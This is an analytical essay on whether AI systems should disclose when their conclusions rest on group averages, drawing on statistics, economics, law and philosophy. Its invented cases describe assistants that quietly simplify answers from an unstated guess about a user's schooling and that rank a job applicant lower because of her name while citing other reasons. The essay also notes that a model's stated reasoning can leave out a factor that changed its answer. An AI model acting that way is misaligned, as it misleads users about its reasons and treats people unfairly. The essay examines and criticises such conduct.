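# Should AI systems disclose when a conclusion rests on group-level generalization?

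## What group-level generalization is and what it means to disclose it

A group-level generalization is a statement about what is usual or average in a group, used to draw a conclusion about one member. Doctors, insurers, employers and lenders reason this way every day, and so do AI systems. A group-basis disclosure is a statement to the user or the person judged that a conclusion rests on such a generalization. It differs from telling people that they are dealing with an AI, because someone can know that without realising that the answer describes an average.

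Today's assistants run on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text that build a reply by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Many of them first write out reasoning, which they produce by the same process. A factor can change the answer without appearing in this reasoning, even though the reasoning reads like a record of how the model reached its answer.

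### Three invented cases

A man of 58 asks an assistant how likely he is to have a heart attack in the next ten years. The assistant answers "about 3 percent". That is the average for men his age, and the assistant has no other information about him.

A tenant misspells several words when she asks an AI assistant how to get her deposit back. The assistant guesses that she had little schooling. Without mentioning this guess, it gives her three easy sentences and leaves out the exceptions it would have included if she had spelled everything correctly.

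An employer gives an AI assistant twelve job applications and asks it to rank them. Daniel's application comes fourth. When the employer changes only the name, to Danielle, the same application comes seventh. Both times, the assistant gives reasons about experience and references.

In the first two cases the generalization concerns the user. In the hiring case it concerns a third person who never sees the conversation, so any disclosure would reach the user, not the applicant. The cases also differ in where the information about group membership comes from. The man stated his age and sex, the assistant inferred the tenant's schooling, and the applicant's sex was indicated only by a first name.

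*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) studied a situation like the tenant's. It asked language models 100 questions about eligibility for government benefits and counted the questions on which the rate of "yes" answers differed significantly between an identity group and a reference group, such as women and men. Eligibility should depend on the rules and the person's circumstances.

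### Base rates, reference classes and individual evidence

The 3 percent in the man's answer is a base rate, which is how common an outcome is in a group before anything is known about the individual. Individual evidence is information about the particular person, such as his blood pressure, symptoms or stated wishes.

Base rates matter even when individual evidence is available. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a draft chapter of the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's book on profiling, borrows an example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In a town where 85 percent of the taxis are green and 15 percent are blue, a taxi runs a car off the road, and a witness who is right 80 percent of the time thinks it was blue. The taxi was probably green, though most people side with the witness. Out of 100 such accidents, 15 would involve blue taxis and 85 would involve green ones.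 The witness would correctly identify 12 of the blue taxis and mistake 17 of the green ones for blue, so 17 of the 29 reports of a blue taxi (59 percent) would be wrong. An assistant that ignored base rates in order to treat everyone as an individual would often be wrong.

A base rate depends on the group with which a person is compared, called the reference class, and everyone belongs to many such groups. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, describes observing a population of men with diabetes for ten years and counting the heart attacks, which gives a probability for that class. If the man of 58 has diabetes and did not think to mention it, he belongs both to the class of men his age and to the class of men with diabetes, and the two figures will differ. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, explains that the probability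 of an event can change with the way one classifies it. He argues that the main views of probability all have versions of this problem, though philosophers usually treat it as a defect of the view that probabilities are frequencies. Telling the man "This is the average for men of 58, with or without diabetes" is therefore more useful than telling him "This is an average", because he then knows what to ask next.

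The line between group and individual evidence is less firm than the definitions suggest. Schauer's chapter starts with a real lawsuit, brought after a bus forced Betty Smith's car off the road in Winthrop, Massachusetts, one night in 1941. She could not identify the bus, but she showed that only one company had a licence to run buses on that route. The judge refused to let a jury consider the case, and the state's highest court agreed, because she had only "mathematical chances" and no direct evidence. Schauer argues that the same court would almost certainly have let a jury hear her if she had claimed to have glimpsed the company's name at night, in fog, without her glasses and from 300 feet, even though that evidence would have been much weaker.

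Direct evidence also depends on generalizations. Schauer imagines a blind passenger who recognises the bus by its sound. The passenger's testimony has value only because most sounds of that kind have come from buses in the past, and Schauer argues that the same is true of sight. Liu and Liang (2020) present the same challenge with an everyday example. Hearing one person call another "sweetie" supports the belief that they are a couple only because, usually, only couples talk like that. Schauer concludes that the difference between the particular and the general is mostly one of degree.

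A duty to disclose every use of a generalization would apply to every answer, so the disclosures would be uninformative. Even if the man had supplied his blood pressure, the assistant would have had to interpret it through studies of other people with similar readings. The duty has to be limited to conclusions, like the one in the hiring case, that would have been different if the person had belonged to another group and everything known about them personally had stayed the same.

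### Proxies

A proxy is a trait that stands in for another because the two occur together, as a first name does for sex or spelling does for schooling. Programmers often leave race out of a system's training data. But, as *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* points out, zip code, income and prior arrests correlate strongly with race, and scholars disagree on what makes a variable a proxy for it.

In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025), the legal theorist Deborah Hellman tries to explain why they do not. Hellman first notes that banning proxies one by one does not work. A system that may not use zip code, or attendance at a women's college, will find another feature that predicts almost as well. This happens without any motive, because the system only searches for whatever predicts the outcome. Hellman then sorts the existing definitions into three families.

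- **Statistical.** On one such account, by Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, a trait is a proxy when it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected trait. Take a life insurer whose algorithm notices that an applicant belongs to a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because it goes with the genes, so it counts as a proxy.
- **Explanatory.** Here a trait is a proxy when past discrimination or injustice explains the correlation. This covers zip code and race, which the Prince and Schwarcz test misses, because zip code also predicts loan repayment through wealth and income. But it probably misses the Facebook group, which people would join in a society with no such history.
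- **Intentional.** In US constitutional law a trait becomes a proxy when someone uses it in order to select for the protected trait. The leading case, from 1979, concerned a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for state jobs at a time when 97.7 percent of veterans were men.

Hellman thinks nobody can choose among these definitions without first saying what is wrong with discrimination, because calling a trait a proxy means saying that it should be treated the same as the trait behind it. That is a good reason to keep the loose definition when discussing disclosure, since no theory of discrimination is needed to find out that a first name moved an application from fourth place to seventh. However, disclosing a proxy can be truthful but unhelpful. If a lender says "we considered your zip code," the customer may still not learn what the zip code stood for. Spelling raises another difficulty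 because it is a proxy for schooling but also individual evidence of how well someone spells.

### Statistical discrimination

Economists have studied this kind of reasoning for half a century as statistical discrimination. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, define it as using individuals' observable characteristics as a proxy for characteristics that matter to the outcome but that the decision-maker cannot observe. The theory does not assume that decision-makers dislike anyone, whereas earlier work, most notably Gary Becker's, explained discrimination by employers' distaste for certain workers.

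Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, introduces the idea with a traveller in a strange town who always dines outside the hotel. The hotel's food would sometimes have been better, but the rule is rational if finding out about restaurants takes enough time or money and the traveller believes that the hotel is the worse choice at least half the time. Similarly, an employer who believes that Black or female applicants are less qualified on average, and who finds it too costly to learn about each applicant, will take skin colour or sex "as a proxy for relevant data not sampled". If the employer also has test scores, they will combine them with the group average, relying more on the average when the test is less reliable, so two applicants from different groups with the same score can receive different predictions.

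Phelps took differences between groups, or employers' belief in them, as the starting point. In a 1973 paper, Kenneth Arrow showed that the differences need not exist before employers believe in them. In Arrow's model, as Fang and Moro describe it, employers can see a worker's race for free, must pay to find out whether the worker is skilled, and hold some prior belief about each group. Workers decide whether to pay for training. If employers expect few skilled workers in one group, its members gain less from training, fewer of them train, and the belief comes true. A generalization can therefore fit the data perfectly even when people's use of it produced the pattern it describes.

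Quartz reports that the economist William Spriggs saw the concept as an example of how racism gets into economic theory, because it presents bigoted beliefs as conclusions people draw from observing differences between groups. His objection is strongest when nobody made those observations. The National Academies' *Theories of Discrimination*, a chapter from a book on measuring racial discrimination, partly answers it by reserving the term for beliefs that match the actual distributions and treating action based on a prejudiced stereotype as prejudice.

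Phelps's argument applies only partly to AI assistants. The employer he describes relies on group information because individual information is expensive, but an assistant can often get individual information by asking. The man of 58 could have typed in his blood pressure in a few seconds, and the tenant could have said how much detail she wanted.

### Accuracy, permission and disclosure

People who argue about group-level generalization tend to confuse three questions: whether the generalization is accurate, whether anyone may use it for the purpose at hand, and whether the person who uses it should disclose that they did.

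The accuracy of a group-level generalization should be tested, not assumed. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) surveys newer economic models in which decision-makers hold mistaken beliefs about groups. Language models also make mistakes about groups. *Necessary for What?* (2026) examined models that answer survey questions in place of real respondents. Given a person's demographic record, the models made groups look more alike than they are. They kept differences in circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religious and ethnic groups. The differences that remained depended more on the demographic label in the prompt than on the individual respondent.

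A group-level generalization can be accurate and still be impermissible to use. According to the National Academies chapter, statistical discrimination in hiring is illegal even though it may be economically rational, and Hellman thinks the law is right to forbid it. Institutions do not consistently avoid such generalizations, however. Starr (2023) documents diagnostic algorithms that make it harder for Black patients to get care than for other patients with identical symptoms, and courts that use race- and sex-specific tables to calculate compensation for injuries.

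Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with relying on group statistics. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, as Lever reports, sees nothing obviously wrong with it when finer evidence is unavailable or too hard to get; if a particular case is wrong, some other feature of the treatment makes it so. The Prindle Institute's *Stereotyping and Statistical Generalization* discusses a judge who took a Black lawyer in a suit and tie for a defendant. Most Black people who entered that courtroom may have been defendants, but the essay argues that this would not have excused the judge, because the injury is being constantly suspected and presumed guilty, which a correct base rate does not lessen. Phelps, who built the statistical theory of discrimination, similarly concluded, "Discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical."

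A more modest test for assistants also exists, which checks only whether a group is relevant to the answer. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) has a model check each identity term in a question and call it critical if removing it would change which facts, rules or constraints the correct answer requires. Age and sex are critical in the heart attack case, but the tenant's schooling is not, because the law on deposits is the same for everyone. A trait can be relevant to a prediction even when using it is not allowed.

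Whether a generalization is accurate and permissible to use does not determine whether a system should disclose it. The figure of 3 percent may be correct, and no one would object to its use, yet the man may leave believing that someone has assessed his heart. In the hiring case, disclosure would be far from enough. Telling Danielle that her name lowered her ranking by three places would give her grounds for a complaint, but it would not make the ranking any more lawful.

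### Three forms of disclosure

The simplest form of disclosure is a sentence in the answer. The assistant could have written: "Among men of 58, about 3 in 100 have a heart attack within ten years. I know nothing about your own blood pressure or medical history." The number is the same as before, but the man now knows which group it describes and what would change it. A sentence like this can be fitted closely to the case, but the assistant has to produce it. That is hard to count on when the assistant guessed the group without saying so or inferred it from a first name. The disclosure also reaches only the person in the conversation.

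The person judged receives a legally required notice of reasons after the decision. The best-known example is the adverse action notice, which a US lender must give when it refuses credit or worsens the terms. This notice states the main reasons or the right to ask for them. The law sets what such a notice must contain, and the list of reasons need not show that one of them depends on comparing the applicant with other people.

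A standing warning is a statement that accompanies every score in the same words. Some American courts attach one to the risk scores that judges see at sentencing, to remind them that the score describes a group of offenders and not the individual defendant. Judges see the warning before they decide, when it can still affect the sentence. But because the wording is fixed, they can't learn from it how much a particular defendant's score depends on group data.

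## Measuring how far a conclusion rests on group membership

Anyone who knows the formula behind a score can work out how much the score depends on group data. The standard formula comes from educational testing. A test result is partly luck, so a person with a very high score has probably had some good luck, and their true ability probably lies a little closer to the average. The best estimate falls somewhere between the two:

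estimate = r × individual score + (1 − r) × group mean

The weight r is the reliability of the test. It equals the variance of true quality within the group, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the measurement error. Variance is a measure of spread, the square of the standard deviation. The estimate rests entirely on the group mean when r is 0 (a worthless test), and not at all when r is 1 (a perfect test).

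Brennan and Lee (2022), in *Correcting for Bias*, credit the formula to a 1947 work by Kelley and use it to estimate the share of questions an examinee would get right if luck played no part. Their group is everyone who took the test. Phelps's model of hiring uses the same equation with two groups instead of one. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, call its two parts a group effect, (1 − r) times the mean, and an individual effect, r times the score.

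Suppose two groups of applicants have average true quality of 60 and 50, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group, and an applicant scores 70 on a test. If the test's errors also have a standard deviation of 10, then r = 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5. The estimate of the applicant's true quality is 65 if they are in the higher group and 60 if they are in the lower one. With a better test, whose errors have a standard deviation of 5, r = 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8 and the estimates are 68 and 66. With no test, the estimates are 60 and 50.

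Group membership can also affect the estimate through r, the test's reliability. Phelps assumed that tests predict ability more reliably for Black applicants than for white ones. Aigner and Cain find this implausible, since the Scholastic Aptitude Test had been found to predict college grades less reliably for Black students. In either case, a difference in reliability leads an employer to give different estimates to people with the same score, even if the group averages are equal. If both groups average 60 and r is 0.8 in the first and 0.5 in the second, a score of 70 produces an estimate of 68 in the first group and 65 in the second, while a score of 50 produces 52 and 55. A disclosure that mentioned only group averages would leave out this effect.

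### Three possible triggers

A duty to disclose needs a trigger, a condition that determines when it applies. Using the formula, we could base the trigger on the weight on the group, on whether the group was decisive, or on how much accuracy the system would lose by ignoring the group. We can see how these differ by supposing the employer sets a pass mark of 62.

| Test | Weight on group mean | Estimate in higher group | Estimate in lower group | Does the group decide? | Typical error with and without group data |
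| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error of 5 | 0.2 | 68 | 66 | No, both pass | 4.5 and 4.6 |
| Error of 10 | 0.5 | 65 | 60 | Yes | 7.1 and 7.5 |
| No test | 1 | 60 | 50 | No, both fail | 10.0 and 11.2 |

In the bottom row, there is no test and the employer knows only the applicant's group, yet the group doesn't decide the outcome, because an applicant from either group would fail. Conversely, if the applicant had scored 63 on the better test, the estimates would be 62.4 and 60.4, so the group would decide the outcome even though its weight is only 0.2.

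Whether the group is decisive also depends on the pass mark, which is unrelated to how the employer reasons. If the pass mark rises from 62 to 67, the group becomes decisive with the better test, because 68 passes and 66 fails. It is no longer decisive with the noisier test, because both applicants fail.

A decisiveness trigger picks out the people who have most reason to care. With the noisier test and a pass mark of 62, group membership decides the outcome for everyone who scores from 64 up to 74. If scores follow a bell curve, that is about 23 percent of the higher group and 12 percent of the lower group. With the better test, the range shrinks to between 62.5 and 65, which covers about 8 percent of the higher group and 4 percent of the lower. If the groups are the same size, most of the people in these ranges belong to the higher group and pass because of it, so they are unlikely to complain.

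*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) looks for the same kind of case in a hiring model where women are qualified more often than men. It focuses on applicants with a "muddled" test result and compares men's and women's chances of being hired. This is a sensible place to look because an unclear result leaves the employer's estimate close to the base rate for the applicant's sex.

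The trigger also requires someone to choose a comparison group. Suppose a third group has a mean of 53. On the noisier test, a member of that group who scored 70 would get an estimate of 61.5 and fail. An applicant from the lowest group, whose estimate is 60, could truthfully be told that they would have passed as a member of the highest group but still failed as a member of the middle group.

A weight trigger needs no pass mark, so it is the natural choice when the answer is an estimate rather than a pass or fail. When the man of 58 hears that his risk of a heart attack is 3 percent, for example, all the weight is on the group, and he should know that. But the weight on a group mean is easy to mistake for the effect of a trait, which is the weight multiplied by the gap between the means. In the worked example, that effect is 2 points with the better test, 5 with the noisier one and 10 with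 no test. If men and women had the same mean and the same r, the noisier test would still put a weight of 0.5 on the mean, but an applicant's sex would make no difference.

The accuracy figures in the table compare an employer who uses separate group means with one who applies a single formula to everyone, using an overall mean of 55 (the groups are the same size). With the noisier test, ignoring the group raises the typical error from 7.1 points to 7.5. That is a small loss, considering that group membership was deciding the outcome for more than a fifth of the higher group. An employer who learned this might well stop using group data and so have no group-level generalization to disclose.

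This measure describes a whole system, so it can't show what happened to one applicant, but it is the only one of the three that depends on whether the generalization is true. Suppose both groups average 55, but the employer believes one averages 60 and the other 50. With the noisier test, using group membership then raises the typical error from 7.1 to 7.5, while the weights and the decided cases stay the same for any given score. Aigner and Cain assume employers don't make such mistakes, reasoning that competitors with correct beliefs would drive a mistaken employer out of business. But an employer can rarely check its beliefs against experience, because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

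So the decisiveness trigger should be used for decisions, while an estimate should be reported with the trait's weight and the amount by which the trait changed the estimate. The loss of accuracy is relevant to whether to use group membership at all.

### The objection that a test score is a group statistic too

The applicant's score can also be seen as group-level evidence, although the discussion so far has treated only the mean that way. A score of 70 predicts good work only because people who scored 70 in the past tended to work well, and the value of r also comes from past test-takers. On this view, the formula combines two generalizations, one about people of the same sex and another about people with the same score, and the true weight on groups is always 1.

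The economist Lester Thurow defined statistical discrimination as judging an individual on the average characteristics of their group "rather than upon his or her own characteristics". In a footnote, Aigner and Cain call this definition meaningless until someone says whether a test score is an "own" characteristic or also refers to the population with that score. They ask the same question about age.

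Witnesses raise the same difficulty. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) compare two versions of the Blue Bus case. In one, an eyewitness who is right about 70 percent of the time says that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70 percent of the buses in the area. Courts accept the witness but typically refuse to find against the company on its market share. Yet the court relies on a proportion in both versions, because about thirty of every hundred buses that this witness identifies as Blue Bus buses will belong to someone else.

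Schauer built a general defence of generalization on this kind of observation in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), which includes the Blue Bus chapter. For Schauer, a generalization can be sound even if most members of the group don't fit it, as long as the trait makes the outcome more likely than it is in the wider population. He discusses the US rule that made airline pilots retire at 60. Giving each pilot medical tests instead would also be generalizing, from test results rather than age, and would be better only if the tests predicted more accurately. So where using race or sex is wrong, it must be wrong for some reason other than that it is generalizing.

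The triggers still work despite this objection, because they can apply even when the score relies on generalization. They require only a chosen trait, such as sex, and a comparison between people who differ in it. The disclosure then has to name that trait.

### Which group to compare with

Naming the trait raises the reference class problem. The applicant from the lower group may also have taken a course whose graduates average 58, with the same spread. With the noisier test, a score of 70 becomes 60 if the employer uses the group's mean and 64 if the employer uses the graduates' mean. Only the second estimate passes, and the formula does not determine which mean to use.

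Hájek responds by treating conditional probabilities as basic. The figure for men of 58 and the figure for men of 58 with diabetes are each correct given what they assume, and there is no unconditional probability behind them for them to estimate. This removes the puzzle about which figure is the real one but leaves open which one the man should act on.

In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) shows how the same person can be given different risk estimates. He imagines a student, Karl, who is about to sit a statistics exam. Karl's risk of failing could be estimated from the share of his other exams that he has failed, or from the share of other students who failed statistics. Say the first share is 10 percent and the second is 40 percent (the numbers are invented). Each is a reasonable figure for someone who has only that information. Someone with both would need to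 work out how able Karl is and how hard the exam is, which Dawid says is possible in principle but takes advanced mathematics.

Karl's own record and the failure rate in statistics are both frequencies in a class, although his record looks like individual evidence and the failure rate looks like group evidence. The only difference is that his record is drawn from a class of exams rather than a class of students, and someone still has to decide which exams are comparable.

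Dawid also explains that a group frequency can stand in for a person's risk when the observer has no information that distinguishes the members of the group, so that swapping their names would not change any of the observer's predictions. Statisticians call this exchangeability. The students don't have to be equally able, as long as the observer can't tell them apart. Once the observer learns that Karl is particularly bright, the overall failure rate no longer gives the right risk for him, though it is still correct for the group.

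In practice, people narrow the group. To estimate the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year, an insurer might look at people who match him in age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise. Dawid calls the result an "individualized" risk rather than an individual one. It depends on which traits the insurer chose, and it may leave out things the insurer knows about Sam. Dawid sees little evidence that the figure would settle down as the insurer adds more traits, to what he calls the "deep" risk. Evidence would also be hard to collect, because each added trait shrinks the matching group, until only Sam is left.

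Information can get lost when a group figure is presented as a personal one. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her breast cancer risk at 87 percent. Dawid traces the number to the website of a genetics company, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Jolie named her gene and added that the risk differs from woman to woman, so she disclosed more than most people would. But readers still could not tell that 87 percent was the top of a range for a group.

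Dawid reaches a more encouraging result by checking individual forecasts against what happens. In a place where it rains on half the days, a forecaster who always says 50 percent will be right on average but useless. A stricter check compares the forecasts with the frequency of rain on subsets of days chosen using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays after two wet days. Dawid proves that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass every check of this kind, their forecasts must eventually agree. So for a given body of information there is, in the long run, essentially one correct set of probabilities. Different information gives a different set, and usually nobody can compute either.

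This is useful for disclosure because an assistant can say which facts its figure takes into account, even if it can't say what the man's "real" risk is. A statement of which facts were used is true or false regardless of which view of probability is right.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) similarly argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem for predictions about large numbers of people, but cannot solve it for a single person. An ideal reference class is one that no further division could improve, and nobody can verify this with finite data because the condition covers every possible way of dividing the class. A hospital can therefore have good grounds for trusting its risk scores overall and still be unable to assure a particular patient that they were in the right group. Devanesan rejects Jonathan Fuller's proposal that medicine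 treat the patient's probability as a degree of belief about that patient alone, arguing that it misidentifies the real issue and offers no meaningful solution.

### Attempts to separate individual from statistical evidence

Many lawyers and philosophers still think the eyewitness offers something that market share does not. If they could identify it, a duty to disclose could apply wherever it was missing, and nobody would have to choose a list of traits.

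Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) offers a causal answer. As Blome-Tillmann summarises it in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, evidence for a fact is individual if the fact caused the evidence. In Thomson's example, a driver swerves to avoid a taxi and crashes. She knows only that it was a taxi. The town has two taxi companies, and the Red Cab Company owns most of the taxis. If a witness had seen a red taxi, the testimony would count as individual evidence because the taxi's colour would have caused it. The accident did not cause the Red Cab Company to own most of the town's taxis, so its share of them is not individual evidence that its taxi was involved.

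This fits the weighting formula well. Aigner and Cain's model assumes that a score equals true skill plus random error, so skill is a cause of the score but not of the applicant's sex. The two halves of the formula differ in this way, even though an employer has to learn from past applicants how to use both.

If individual evidence must be caused by the outcome, a blood pressure reading today would not be individual evidence for a heart attack eight years from now, because the heart attack can't cause the reading. Widening the definition to include evidence that helps to cause the outcome, or shares a cause with it, would also admit age, because ageing contributes to heart disease. The average for men of 58 would then start to look like individual evidence.

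Blome-Tillmann has two further objections to the causal definition of individual evidence. In the first, Hannah climbs the fence at a rodeo without paying, and hundreds of people in the ticket line follow her example. The organisers count 1,000 people in the seats and only 300 paid admissions, pick Hannah at random and sue her. Their evidence is purely statistical, but the definition would count it as individual because Hannah's own act caused it. The second objection is that the definition excludes honest mistakes. If the taxi was green, its being red did not cause anything, so the testimony of a careful witness who mistook it for red would not count as individual evidence. An assistant that applied this definition would have to establish whether its conclusion was true before it could decide whether to make a disclosure.

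Enoch and colleagues instead consider whether a belief is sensitive, meaning that the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. They use a lottery as their model. A ticket holder with a one-in-a-million chance of winning does not know that the ticket has lost until she reads the winning numbers in a newspaper. She knows then, even if the possibility of a misprint leaves the same one-in-a-million chance of error. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have shown it, but the odds would have been the same. Likewise, if another company's bus had caused the accident, the witness would probably have said so, but the Blue Bus Company would still have owned 70 percent of the buses.

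Sensitivity in this sense is either present or absent, but Aigner and Cain's algebra also lets us measure it by degree. If an applicant's true skill were 10 points lower, their expected score would fall by 10 points and the estimate by 10 × r, which is 8 points with the better test, 5 with the noisier one and none without a test. So r measures how much the conclusion changes with the facts about the person, as well as how much weight the score gets. It is also how much the estimate rises, on average, for each point of skill an applicant gains, so a low r can discourage training in the way Arrow described.

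There are counterexamples to defining individual evidence as sensitive evidence. Blome-Tillmann imagines Sarah, who is on her way to the pub when she sees people sneaking into a stadium and joins them. Cameras show her inside, and 70 percent of the crowd did not pay. If she had not sneaked in, she would have been in the pub and the court would not have found against her. The finding is therefore sensitive, though the evidence against her is as statistical as the evidence against anyone else in the stadium. One could reply that the court's method should be held fixed. The court looks at photographs of Sarah and at the attendance figures, so it would have found against her whenever she was there, even if she had paid. But if the method is to look at photographs of *whoever* was there, the counterexample returns. The result therefore depends on how the method is described, and choosing a description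 is much like choosing a reference class.

Hannah's case is a problem here too, because without her example nobody would have climbed the fence. Honest mistakes are also a problem, since a false belief can never be sensitive. Enoch and colleagues claim only that sensitivity captures something relevant "often enough, in sufficiently central cases". Blome-Tillmann answers that if the ordinary gatecrasher is a central case, then Sarah and Hannah are as well. Michael Pardo has argued that the law should care about a related property, safety (roughly, that the belief could not easily have been wrong). In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against Pardo and against counterexamples.

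More important for disclosure, Enoch and colleagues concede that it would be a kind of fetishism to choose, for your own children, a criminal court system that convicts only on philosophically respectable evidence over one that convicts fewer innocent people. They distrust statistical evidence in court because of incentives instead. If a court would fine John because of the attendance figures, buying a ticket does him no good. Discarding group data would be the choice they warn against, whereas telling people about it does not reduce accuracy.

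Whether people can control a trait is a poor test of whether a conclusion drawn from it rests on group membership. The test works for a payment record, which people can change, and for age, which they can't. But patients can't control the result of a genetic test either, and that result is about as individual as evidence gets. People also choose their neighbourhood, their college and sometimes their religion, yet conclusions from any of these can be plain group-level generalizations. Control does matter when telling a refused borrower what they could do differently.

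None of these proposals yields a boundary that a system could apply case by case. The causal and sensitivity accounts explain why a test score seems closer to the person than a group average does, and r expresses that closeness as a number. A duty to disclose can use r and a list of traits without settling where the boundary lies.

### Why the formula does not carry over to language models

In Phelps's model of hiring, a single number, r, captures how far the employer relies on group membership. A language model has billions of parameters, and no single one is the weight on sex. The influence of a first name is spread across many of them and can vary with the rest of the application, so it may be large for one job and absent for another. Asking the model for its reasons may not reveal this influence, because the reasons it gives can leave out a factor that changed the answer.

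The remaining method is to change the input and observe how the output changes. For the employer in the worked example, two changes would be enough. Raising the score from 70 to 80 raises the estimate by 5, so r is 0.5. Moving the applicant to the other group also changes the estimate by 5, so the employer must believe the group means are 10 points apart. With a language model, the results of these two changes apply only to that application in that wording. The answer may also differ between two runs on identical input, in which case a single comparison proves little.

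Of the three triggers, decisiveness is the easiest to measure, because it requires only the model's outputs. If the employer in the hiring case interviews the top five applicants, Daniel, ranked fourth, gets an interview and Danielle, ranked seventh, does not. This shows that the name decided the outcome, without anyone needing to know any weights, provided the result holds over repeated runs, which paired-input tests can check. The loss of accuracy is much harder to measure, because it requires data on how people turned out and a version of the model that ignores sex. Removing the name may not be enough, since the model may be able to infer an applicant's sex from other details, such as a women's college listed in the application.

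The tenant's case fits the formula least. The assistant guessed at her schooling and then wrote three simple sentences, so there is no score, estimate or pass mark. Someone would have to compare the answer she got with the one she would have got if her spelling had been perfect, and judge whether leaving out the exceptions made it a different answer.

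## The case for disclosure and the case against it

An AI system that can detect when a person's group membership determined its conclusion still needs a reason to disclose this. The most practical reason is that people can correct a conclusion once they know what information it left out.

### Correcting an answer and knowing how far to trust it

A conclusion drawn from a group will be wrong about some of its members. Those members often have individual evidence that would correct the conclusion, such as a blood pressure reading, but won't think to offer it unless they know it is missing. So the system should tell them when its conclusion rests on data about the group rather than about them.

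In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) describes people using this kind of information. The Australian government looked for welfare overpayments with an algorithm that spread each person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year. If a seasonal worker earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half (the numbers are invented), the algorithm would assume they earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing and rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without knowing the details of their own case. This average covered one person's year, not a group of people, but the remedy was the same because people who knew about the average could show why it didn't fit them.

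However, people with good news have more reason to come forward. Suppose a lender expects 10 percent of borrowers in a neighbourhood to default, but half of them have a 5 percent risk and the other half 15 percent. The lender tells everyone that it relied on the neighbourhood, and the safer borrowers who have payment records send them in. The lender can then infer that anyone who sent nothing is probably riskier, and charge them more. Its predictions have improved, but a safe borrower who kept no records is worse off than before the disclosure. This problem doesn't arise for the man of 58, who has no reason to hide bad news from an assistant he is asking for advice.

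A user with no individual evidence to offer may still need to know where a figure came from, because how much to rely on it depends on what it already takes into account. "About 3 percent" reads the same whether the assistant used only the man's age and sex or his full medical history. One could reply that if 3 percent is the best estimate given what anyone knows about him, he should act on it whatever its source. A warning that it is "only an average" might lead him to ignore it, and people already give base rates too little weight, as the taxi example showed.

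That reply is right about the estimate but leaves out what he might do next. Suppose a blood pressure reading would lower the estimate to 1 percent for five in seven men like him and raise it to 8 percent for the other two, which averages out at 3. He would then have good reason to get the reading. If the 3 percent already included it, he would gain nothing by taking it again. A good disclosure changes how willing he is to look for more evidence without changing his estimate.

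### Treating people as individuals

Even if Danielle had nothing to add to her application in the hiring case, many people would object that the assistant failed to treat her as an individual. In *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Munch and Knudsen discuss what this complaint means, using the example of Parker, a college's head of admissions. Parker glances at Muhammad's CV and discards it because the name suggests to Parker that Muhammad belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate.

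They quote Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's 2011 definition, under which Parker treats Muhammad as an individual if and only if he uses all the relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. Parker had the CV and barely used it, so he did not treat Muhammad as an individual. Someone who ignored a relevant base rate would also fail to meet the definition.

Lippert-Rasmussen's definition could support an argument for disclosure, though it does not mention it. People are entitled to have the available information about them considered. Someone who learns that a conclusion rests on their group can often tell that information about them was left out, and can object. The definition is particularly demanding for an assistant, because information it could get by asking one question is surely "reasonably available".

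Benjamin Eidelson objects that Lippert-Rasmussen has turned a particular way of wronging people into a general duty to be careful with evidence. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), Eidelson starts instead from the idea that people matter as individuals because they can shape their own lives. He concludes that anyone judging a person must give reasonable weight to relevant, reasonably available evidence of the choices by which that person has shaped their life. Ignoring those choices is like judging a work of art while disregarding everything the artist did to the raw materials.

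The account also applies beyond race. An applicant whom an employer rejects over a criminal record, despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation, has the same complaint as Muhammad. But Eidelson argues that respecting someone's individuality never requires leaving out true and relevant information, and that an inference from race conflicts with that respect only when it crowds out evidence of the person's own choices. Respect sometimes even favours considering race. If racial bias has distorted some of the indicators a college uses for admissions, a college that ignores race will misread what applicants have achieved.

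Eidelson does not discuss cases like the hiring one, but Eidelson's account has a surprising consequence for it. The assistant ranked Danielle three places lower because of her name, but it also read her experience and references and gave them weight, so the name did not crowd out her record. The assistant may therefore have treated her as an individual in Eidelson's sense, even though her name decided whether she got an interview. The objection to the ranking would then have to rest on something else, such as the legal ban on sex discrimination. A disclosure designed around this account would list what the system had not looked at ("I have not read the work samples") and might never mention a group.

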